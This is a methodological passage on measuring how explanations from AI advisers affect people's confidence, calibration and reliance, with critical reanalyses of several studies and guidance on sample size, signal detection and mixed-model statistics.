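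The researchers could compare these estimates with the models' own. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the researchers recorded these without showing them to participants. The researchers chose questions from across the range of probabilities, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read answers that varied in stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and in length of explanation (long, short or none). The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The versions without an explanation had nine words, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

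| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error (points)** | | | |
| The model's own probabilities | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, wording matched to the model's probability | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (AUC)** | | | |
| The model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
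| People, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a UC Irvine press release (2025), Steyvers calls the first problem the "calibration gap" and the second the "discrimination gap". The calibration gap between people and the model was about 14 to 16 points on the multiple-choice questions but only 2 on the trivia questions. The discrimination gap was large for all three models. People who thought they knew a subject well did not judge the answers significantly better.

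People were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and least confident when it came with none. But long explanations did not help them recognise right answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers count as moderate evidence of no difference. Both figures are low partly because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to how probable the model's answer was. The nine-word versions come close to prediction-only advice, so this comparison is the paper's best evidence about what the reasons themselves add, and the only measured effect was higher confidence.

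To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's own probability, Steyvers and colleagues filtered the results of the second experiment. For GPT-3.5, they kept estimates for "not sure" explanations only if the model's probability was at most 65%, for "somewhat sure" explanations only if it was above 65% and at most 75%, and for "sure" explanations only if it was above 75%. As the table shows, calibration and discrimination both improved.

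No participant used a system with matched wording, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. The improvement is therefore probably somewhat exaggerated. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20.3 points and discrimination was 0.65, both still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded explanations gave similar results.

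Matched wording did not improve people's own decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They were better able to tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to correct them. In a job where they could look something up or ask a colleague, knowing which answers to doubt might have prevented mistakes.

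The models in this experiment are old, and current ones may express doubt differently. People can also learn from experience. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was right after seeing how confident it was. With ordinary confidence signals, the share of right answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90% over the session, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. They improved even when the signals were distorted or reversed. Researchers should therefore check whether calibration changes during a session before assuming it will stay the same in long-term use.

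### An experiment in which confidence did not rise

Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to check eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence. The same experiment appears in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so a review should count it only once.

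The type of explanation had no detectable effect on confidence (p = 0.652), and the three group means were almost identical, at just under 6 out of 7. Yet participants rated the verdict explanations as more useful than the bare restatement (5.12 against 4.70 out of 7, p = 0.01). Someone who saw only the usefulness ratings might have assumed confidence had risen too.

The documents may explain why the explanations didn't raise confidence. Participants who saw no real explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups). According to the thesis, people were also slightly more confident in decisions for which they reported using the evidence (5.82 against 5.62). Participants without explanations may therefore have gained confidence from the documents, while the others gained it from the explanations. If so, the explanations left confidence unchanged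 but replaced some of the checking it would otherwise have been based on.

The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Confidence was also already fairly high without explanations. The study can't show whether anyone was overconfident, because participants rated their confidence in a choice between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and it is hard to say when that choice is wrong. Doing more research may be sensible even if the AI turns out to be right.

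In other experiments, explanations have improved people's judgement of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes one in which this happened when explanations made clear how the AI's reasoning differed from the person's. Researchers therefore have to measure each explanation's effect on confidence rather than assume that confidence will rise.

### Presenting the result

Papers often report that explanations "raised confidence but not accuracy" because the effect on confidence was statistically significant and the effect on accuracy was not. This doesn't establish that confidence rose more than accuracy did. The table shows two invented studies that compare an explanation with prediction-only advice, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

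| Effect of the explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +3 points (−2 to +8) | +1 point (−4 to +6) |
| Confidence | +4 points (+1 to +7) | +9 points (+6 to +12) |
| **Overconfidence** | **+1 point (−5 to +7)** | **+8 points (+2 to +14)** |

Both studies found a significant rise in confidence and no significant rise in accuracy. But in the first study, accuracy may well have risen as much as confidence, and the explanation may have done no harm. Only the second gives good evidence that people became more overconfident.

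To get the last row, researchers subtract each participant's share of correct decisions from their mean confidence, then compare the two groups' average differences. They should plan this test in advance and report all three rows together, so that readers see the effect on confidence alongside the effect on accuracy.

Researchers should also report each group's starting gap between confidence and accuracy. If explanations raise confidence by 8 points without changing accuracy, people who were underconfident by 10 points with prediction-only advice would end up underconfident by 2, while people who were overconfident by 10 would end up overconfident by 18.

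## Telling better judgement from greater agreement

Accuracy can mislead too. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they have become no better at judging its answers. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A clerk who accepts 70% of its answers, chosen at random, makes 66 right decisions by accepting 63 right answers and rejecting 3 wrong ones. If an explanation leads her to accept 90% at random, she makes 82 right decisions. Her accuracy has risen by 16 points, although she is no better at telling which answers are wrong.

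### Splitting the result

Researchers can expose this by scoring the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. The clerk's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% when the AI is right and falls from 30% to 10% when it is wrong. The overall effect combines these two changes:

Net change = (AI accuracy × change when it is right) + (AI error rate × change when it is wrong)

For the clerk, this gives 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = +16 points. If an explanation adds *G* points when the AI is right and costs *L* points when it is wrong, the gains and losses cancel out at this AI accuracy:

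Break-even accuracy = L / (G + L)

The clerk's break-even point is 50%. The same formula can compare two kinds of explanation. In the experiment with plates of food, people did 3 points better with rule-based explanations than with example-based ones when the AI was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Rule-based explanations would give better overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than 83% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way at any error rate.

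If an explanation raises accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, it helps however often the AI is wrong. The written rationales for law-school questions raised accuracy in both cases.

### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) split their results this way in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and chose which of five drugs to prescribe. The cases came from a bank of 817 exam questions, of which GPT-4o had answered 73.4% correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a short test without AI.

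For each case, the students went through these steps:

1. They divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs.
2. They predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make them.
3. They saw the advice and divided the points again.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 64 or 65. Two groups saw a single recommended drug, and two saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities. In each pair, one group also read the AI's medical reasoning. All the students knew that the AI was more than 70% accurate, and a proper scoring rule determined their pay. A student's "accuracy" here means the probability she gave to the right drug, so it also reflects how sure she was.

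| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| **Change in points (95% interval)** | **+6.3 (4.9 to 7.7)** | **−4.9 (−8.0 to −1.8)** |

The AI was right in 73% of the 3,855 decisions, so the net change is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points. The net change would be zero if the AI were right about 44% of the time (4.9 / 11.2). This break-even figure is rough, and combining the least and most favourable ends of the two intervals gives a range of 19% to 62%.

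Khanna and colleagues present the result as a paradox that should make regulators wary of requiring explanations. But an AI that was right only 44% of the time would do worse than these students did alone, so no hospital should use it anyway. With the AI in the study, the explanations would do more harm than good only if a point of accuracy lost when the AI was wrong mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a point gained when it was right. This is possible if the AI's mistakes fall on the most dangerous cases.

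The students moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gain doesn't show that they judged the advice better. They also concentrated their points on fewer drugs, which the researchers treat as a sign of greater confidence. On a scale from 0.2 (all drugs equally likely) to 1 (certainty), confidence rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong.

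The researchers suggest that a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take a convincing reason as a sign that the answer is right. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers assumed that the reasons were equally convincing and did not measure whether they were.

When the AI was wrong, the explanations seemed to do more harm if it gave probabilities (−6.6 points) than if it named one drug (−3.1 points). The researchers conclude that probabilities make the problem worse, but going by their reported standard errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

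### Who was harmed

The effect depended heavily on whether a student's first answer was right. The table shows the average probability students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice, without and with an explanation.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student's first answer right** | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% |
| **Student's first answer wrong** | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% |

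Explanations helped most when the AI corrected a student's mistake, and did the most harm when they led a student to abandon a right answer. This pattern is partly a result of arithmetic, because a student who is already wrong has little accuracy left to lose.

The AI's answer caused more of this damage than its explanation did. According to an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, students whose first answer was right when the AI was wrong had assigned 79.9% to the right drug before they saw any advice. Seeing the AI's answer alone lowered that figure by about 44 points, and adding the explanation lowered it by another 14.

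The researchers also split students at the median by competence (how good their first answers were) and by confidence. Students with low competence and high confidence gained most, a net 9.9 points. Students with high competence and low confidence lost most when the AI was wrong, 12.4 points, and gained only 3.6 when it was right. Their net effect is therefore 0.73 × 3.6 − 0.27 × 12.4 = −0.7 points, although the paper's discussion gives it as +1.0.

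This analysis was exploratory, and its evidence is weak. Given the standard errors, the net effect on the competent but unsure students could be anything from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of 3. When the AI was wrong, explanations appeared to hurt competent students about 9 points more than others, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

The paper nevertheless proposes explaining advice only to less competent doctors, which it says would produce a 43% larger gain than explaining it to everyone. That figure compares a gain of 4.7 points with one of 3.3. But the 4.7-point gain applies only to the half of doctors who would get explanations. The other half would gain nothing, so the average gain across all doctors would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining advice to everyone.

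### Measures of reliance

The students' table needs a first answer for every case, and so do two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. These count only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, and the other was wrong:

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the right answer / cases where her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right

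*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where her first answer was right and the AI's was wrong

A person who always chose the better of the two answers would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always copied the AI would score 100% on RAIR but 0% on RSR.

In an invented example, a group's first answers are wrong and the AI is right in 40 cases, and the reverse is true in 20. When the group sees only the AI's prediction, people switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the 40 cases and keep their own in 12 of the 20, so RAIR and RSR are both 60%. When they also see an explanation, they switch in 32 of the 40 and keep their own answer in 8 of the 20, so RAIR rises to 80% and RSR falls to 40%. The group makes four more correct decisions overall, but people switch to the AI's answer 20 percentage points more often both when it is right and when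 it is wrong.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. RAIR was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone, and RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

RAIR and RSR measure what happens when a person and an AI disagree, but they leave out cases where both start right or both start wrong. Like staged studies, they require people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A single participant may have only two or three cases that count towards RSR, so researchers should calculate it for whole groups. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, notes that little research has tested whether such measures are valid across fields.

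When people state probabilities, researchers can ask how accurate someone would have to think the AI was to change her mind as much as she did. With five options, this *implied accuracy*, *m*, satisfies:

odds after advice = odds before advice × 4m / (1 − m)

Here the odds are the ones a person gives to the AI's answer being correct, and the formula assumes that the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the other four options. If a person's confidence in that answer rises from 30% to 90%, they are treating the AI as about 84% accurate.

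Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI was right, students treated it as 83.9% accurate without explanations and 88.2% accurate with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. All four are above the AI's average accuracy of 73%, so by that standard the students gave it too much weight even without explanations. But a student who could tell easy cases from hard ones would be right to trust the AI more on the easy ones.

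### Sensitivity and bias

When an explanation makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, the split alone doesn't show whether their judgement has changed. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from her general willingness to accept them. It needs only two numbers. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and the *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Then:

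Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting. Sensitivity is the same d′ used in measuring confidence, applied here to the AI's answers.

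The table compares two invented explanations, for an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70% | 50% | 66% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Explanation A | 85% | 70% | 74% | 0.51 | −0.78 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 40% | 76% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

Suppose explanations A and B raise accuracy by similar amounts. People shown A just accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. B helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, so it would still improve their accuracy if the AI got worse.

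Greater agreement can still be an improvement. If *q* is the AI's accuracy and accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best bias is:

c = ln[k(1 − q) / q] / d′

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best bias for the prediction-only advice in the table is about −2.7, which means accepting nearly all of the AI's answers. People would then be right 80% of the time, more often than the table shows for either explanation. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best bias is 0, and explanation A moves people in the wrong direction. Researchers should therefore report bias as well as sensitivity, and say which bias would suit the task.

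The formulas break down when someone accepts all or none of the AI's correct answers, or all or none of its wrong ones, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. This is common when each person sees only a few AI mistakes. Researchers can add half a case to each count, or pool the responses and calculate the rates for the whole group. Pooling usually makes sensitivity look a little lower than the typical person's, because it mixes cautious people with trusting ones.

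### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Researchers have worried about indiscriminate agreement since at least 2021, when Bansal and colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, whose experiments Guo's team later reanalysed. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the paper, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern with written explanations of GPT-4o's predictions.

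A summary score can hide this, as a more recent experiment shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

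The effect of an explanation can depend on the user's expertise. The MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of AI advice on skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. If the lay people's figures are percentage points measured against the same baseline, the AI must be right more than about 62% of the time for explanations to improve their accuracy overall, compared with 44% for the medical students.

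An explanation is worse still if it lowers accuracy when it is wrong without raising it when it is right. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it. If the true gain from correct explanations were zero, providing explanations would lower average accuracy unless the AI were always right, though a study of this size could have missed a small gain.

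The explanation can also be right when the answer is wrong, or the reverse. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some with explanations and some without. Explanations helped when accurate ones came with right answers and inaccurate ones with wrong answers. Accurate explanations of wrong answers misled people into agreeing, and inaccurate explanations of right answers also lowered performance. Where experts can grade the explanations, researchers should split the results by explanation quality as well as by whether the AI was right.

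### Do only two-sided explanations help?

In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, 125 high-school graduates judged whether answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 were right. The questions were hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

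One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument written afterwards by another model in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The researchers conclude that the arguments for and against were the only explanation that "genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs".

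The paper doesn't report sensitivity, but readers can work it out. The paper gives the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of all the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
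| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Sensitivity was higher in all four explanation groups than in the answer-only group, so these figures do not support the claim that only two-sided explanations improved discrimination. People who saw the reasoning trace were right as often as people who saw two-sided explanations, and their sensitivity was slightly higher. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, although the paper says this happened only with arguments on both sides.

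The paper also says that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with all four kinds of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%).

The trace and the one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, while the two-sided arguments left this bias almost unchanged. At the study's AI accuracy of 50%, the trace and the two-sided arguments do equally well. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments would be better if the AI were wrong more than half the time, or if accepting a wrong answer were much worse than rejecting a right one.

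The participants' ratings may explain how the trace helped. Participants said it helped them understand the AI's answer in 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with unhelpful ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, and people seem to have responded to it far more strongly than its reliability justified.

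Groups of 25 are too small to show reliably which group judged answers better. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The two-sided group's sensitivity was 0.35 higher than the answer-only group's, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9 if the judgements are treated as independent. The interval for the trace group's advantage over the answer-only group is much the same. The trace group's sensitivity was 0.04 higher than the two-sided group's, but the true difference could plausibly be 0.5 in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements and some people accept nearly everything. The paper's main text reports no significance tests or intervals for these comparisons.

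## Sample size and statistical analysis

Groups of 20 or 25 people, like those in the law-school and entrance-exam experiments, can reveal a very large effect but will usually miss a small one. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 papers from 2012 to 2022 that tested explanations on people. In 194 (88%), the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no *power analysis*, a calculation of how many participants a study needs. Even so, 150 of the 220 papers included conclusions about "users" or "people" in general.

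### How many participants

The *power* of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the effect exists and is as large as the researchers assume. The usual target is 80% power with a 5% threshold for significance. With two equal groups, each group then needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the standardised mean difference, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among participants. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants.

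| Standardised difference | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 58 |
| 0.40 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 174 |
| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.09 | about 1,940 |

The first and last rows use the average effects in Haag's meta-analysis, 0.52 for explained advice against no AI and 0.09 for explained advice against prediction-only advice. A study just large enough to detect the first effect is therefore far too small to detect the second. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, call 0.4 a typical effect in psychology, and detecting even that takes almost 200 people in total.

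The formula can also be used to find the smallest difference a study can reliably detect, which is about 0.63 standard deviations with 40 people per group and about 0.89 with 20. Groups of 20 would probably have been enough to detect the 24-point gain on the law-school questions, but few explanations have effects that large.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.09, only about 6% of such studies will find a significant difference. All of those will overstate the size of the effect at least sevenfold, and about one in five will get its direction wrong. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so readers tend to see these studies.

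### More cases per person

A person's score on 20 cases depends partly on luck, and more cases reduce the luck. In an invented example, people get 70% of cases right on average, their true ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an explanation adds 5 points for everyone. If each person judges *m* cases, the variance of their scores is roughly:

Variance = 0.01 + 0.20 / m

The 0.01 is the square of the 10 points, and the 0.20 is the luck in a single case.

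| Cases per person | Standard deviation of scores | Standardised difference | People per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4 points | 0.22 | 314 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 17.3 points | 0.29 | 188 | 1,880 |
| 20 | 14.1 points | 0.35 | 126 | 2,520 |
| 40 | 12.2 points | 0.41 | 94 | 3,760 |
| 160 | 10.6 points | 0.47 | 71 | 11,360 |

Increasing the number of cases per participant from 5 to 20 reduces the required sample by 188 people per group, but increasing it from 40 to 160 reduces it by only 23. Even with unlimited cases, each group would need 63 people, because adding cases doesn't reduce real differences in ability between participants. Long sessions also tire participants.

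The explanation adds 5 points in every row, yet the standardised difference more than doubles. Brysbaert and Stevens show the same thing in a word-recognition experiment with 1,020 people and 420 words. A related prompt made people about 16 milliseconds faster, and the standardised difference was 0.19 when they averaged each person's times over 20 words and 0.87 when they averaged over all 420.

Researchers therefore shouldn't use a standardised difference from a study with 10 cases per person to plan one with 40. It is safer to start from the smallest improvement worth having, in percentage points. Suppose a hospital decides that an explanation is worth the reading time only if it adds at least 3 percentage points. With 20 cases per person and the figures above, that is a standardised difference of 0.21, which requires about 350 people per group.

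A short test of unaided skill before the experiment can reduce the number of participants needed. If the test scores have a correlation of *r* with the main scores and the analysis adjusts for the test scores, the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many participants. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the sample by a quarter.

### Answers from the same person

One person's answers all depend on the same knowledge, attention and attitude to the AI, so 24 answers from one person contain less information than single answers from 24 people. A statistical test that treats them as separate will overstate how certain the result is. The *design effect* gives the size of the problem:

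Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *ρ* is the within-person correlation, which measures how much more alike two answers from the same person are than two answers from different people.

Buçinca and colleagues made this mistake in their experiment with plates of food. They tested whether explanations raised accuracy by comparing 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each answer came from a different person, and got F = 5.10 and p = .02. The paper doesn't report the within-person correlation, so the following recalculation is only an illustration and assumes a correlation of 0.05, about the same as in the invented example above.

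1. The design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15.
2. The 2,016 answers are worth about 2,016 / 2.15 = 938 independent ones.
3. F falls to 5.10 / 2.15 = 2.37.
4. The p-value rises to about .12.

The estimated gain is still 6 points, but its 95% interval would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 14. Any correlation above roughly 0.014 would push the p-value over .05.

The finding may still hold despite this, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and report the same pattern of significant results. If the second experiment was the same size and this result only just reached significance there, combining the two experiments with the same correction would still give a p-value of about .04. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation when the AI was wrong needs no such correction, because that test used each person's average.

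The simplest way to avoid treating one person's repeated decisions as independent is to calculate one score per person and compare the groups on those scores. A reader can often spot this mistake from the second number in brackets after an F statistic, which should be a little smaller than the number of people but here was 2,014.

### Cases are a sample too

Analyzing one score per person accounts for differences between people but not between cases. A hospital that tests an explanation on 20 lesions wants to know whether the explanation will help with the next thousand. The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973 for experiments with words. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found that researchers still seldom allowed for it.

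If both groups see the same cases, differences in difficulty cancel out. What remains is that the explanation may help with some cases and not with others, which is likely because the AI writes a different explanation for each. The standard error of the measured effect is then roughly:

Standard error = √(2s² / n + t² / k)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores, *n* is the number of people in each group, *t* is the standard deviation of the explanation's effect from case to case, and *k* is the number of different cases. Differences in case difficulty add further error if the groups see different cases, as in the puzzle experiment where Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles separately for each condition.

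If the explanation's effect in the earlier study, with 126 people per group and 20 cases, varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points, an analysis that ignores this variation will give a standard error of 1.8 points when the true figure is 2.9. Even if the explanation had no average effect across all possible cases, that analysis would find a significant effect about 22% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 2,000 people per group, it would do so about 70% of the time, because the study would measure very precisely the explanation's effect on those 20 particular lesions. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) found by simulation that the false positive rate can, at the extreme, be at least ten times the intended rate.

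Allowing for variation between cases also reduces the study's power, its chance of detecting a gain of 5 points, from the planned 80% to about 40%. Adding participants can't solve this, since even an unlimited number of them judging the same 20 cases would raise power to no more than about 60%. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe this limit and note that many researchers expect extra participants to be enough. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items to judge.

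It is better to use more cases without asking each person to judge more of them. If the researchers collect 100 lesions and each person judges 20, the chance of detecting the 5-point gain rises to almost 70% with the same 126 people per group. They should divide the lesions into batches and give each batch to the same number of people in each group, so that neither group gets easier lesions.

Overreliance is measured on the cases the AI gets wrong, which in the maze experiments were 6 of the 30 mazes. Six mistakes are weak evidence of how people will respond to the AI's mistakes in general, however many people take part.

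### One model for people and cases

A *mixed model* allows for differences between people and between cases in a single analysis. For right-or-wrong answers, Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends logistic models, which work with the odds of a right answer and so can't predict an accuracy above 100%. A suitable model for a between-subjects study of explanations is:

log odds that person *i* is right on case *j* = β₀ + β₁Eᵢ + β₂Wⱼ + β₃EᵢWⱼ + uᵢ + aᵢWⱼ + vⱼ + bⱼEᵢ

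| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Eᵢ | ½ if the person saw explanations, −½ if she saw only predictions |
| Wⱼ | 0 if the AI was right on the case, 1 if it was wrong |
| β₀ | The starting level, when the AI is right |
| β₁ | The effect of the explanation when the AI is right |
| β₂ | How much harder it is to answer correctly when the AI is wrong |
| β₃ | How much the explanation's effect changes when the AI is wrong |
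| uᵢ | How good this person is compared with others |
| aᵢ | How much more or less than others she suffers from wrong advice |
| vⱼ | How easy this case is compared with others |
| bⱼ | How much more or less than average the explanation helps on this case |

The first four coefficients are *fixed effects*, which the researchers want to know. The last four terms are *random effects*. For these, the software estimates how much people and cases vary. In the statistics program R, the model takes one line:

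`glmer(correct ~ E * W + (W | person) + (E | case), family = binomial)`

The model has no term for how much the explanation's effect varies from person to person, because in a between-subjects study each person sees only one condition. Judd and colleagues advise including every random effect that the design can estimate. If the software can't fit the model, they suggest dropping complicated terms that are probably close to zero. But researchers shouldn't drop *bⱼ* just to get a smaller p-value, because that term prevents the false positives described above.

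β₁ is the effect when the AI was right, not the overall effect. The effect when the AI was wrong is β₁ + β₃. Researchers can estimate the overall effect by converting the model's predictions to percentages and reweighting the two effects to match the AI's real error rate. The conversion matters because the same change in log odds can change accuracy by very different amounts. An increase of 0.3 raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, but only from 95% to 96%.

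No simple formula gives the power of such a model, so researchers usually simulate it:

1. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting, and estimate from a pilot study how much people and cases vary.
2. Have the computer generate an artificial data set with that effect and the planned numbers of people and cases.
3. Fit the model and note whether the effect is significant.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
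5. Change the number of people or cases until the power reaches 80%.

Brysbaert and Stevens did something similar with real data, repeatedly drawing 40 people and 40 words from the large word-recognition experiment. The average power was only 41%, although the effect in the full data was beyond doubt. A formula-based calculator had overestimated the power. They recommend at least 1,600 answers per condition for experiments on reaction times, but this number may be wrong for studies of accuracy.

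### Showing that an explanation makes no difference

Researchers often write that an explanation "had no effect" because the result was not significant. A small study can easily produce that result even when the explanation works. To support the claim, they need an *equivalence test*, which checks whether any effect is too small to matter.

The researchers first choose the smallest effect that matters, say 3 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of 3 points or more and the other to rule out a loss that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, any effect of the explanation is too small to matter. Equivalently, and more easily, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −3 and +3.

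The table shows three invented studies, each with 20 cases per person, a standard deviation of 14.1 points and, for simplicity, an explanation that works equally well on every case.

| People per group | Estimated effect | p-value for any effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +0.5 points | .87 | −4.7 to +5.7 | Unclear |
| 600 | +0.5 points | .54 | −0.8 to +1.8 | No effect that matters |
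| 2,000 | +1.2 points | .007 | +0.5 to +1.9 | A real effect, but too small to matter |

The first two studies have the same estimate and neither is close to significant, but only the one with 600 people per group supports a claim of no effect. In the smaller study, the explanation could plausibly add 5 points or subtract 4. With 2,000 people per group, the ordinary test detects an effect too small for the hospital to pay for.

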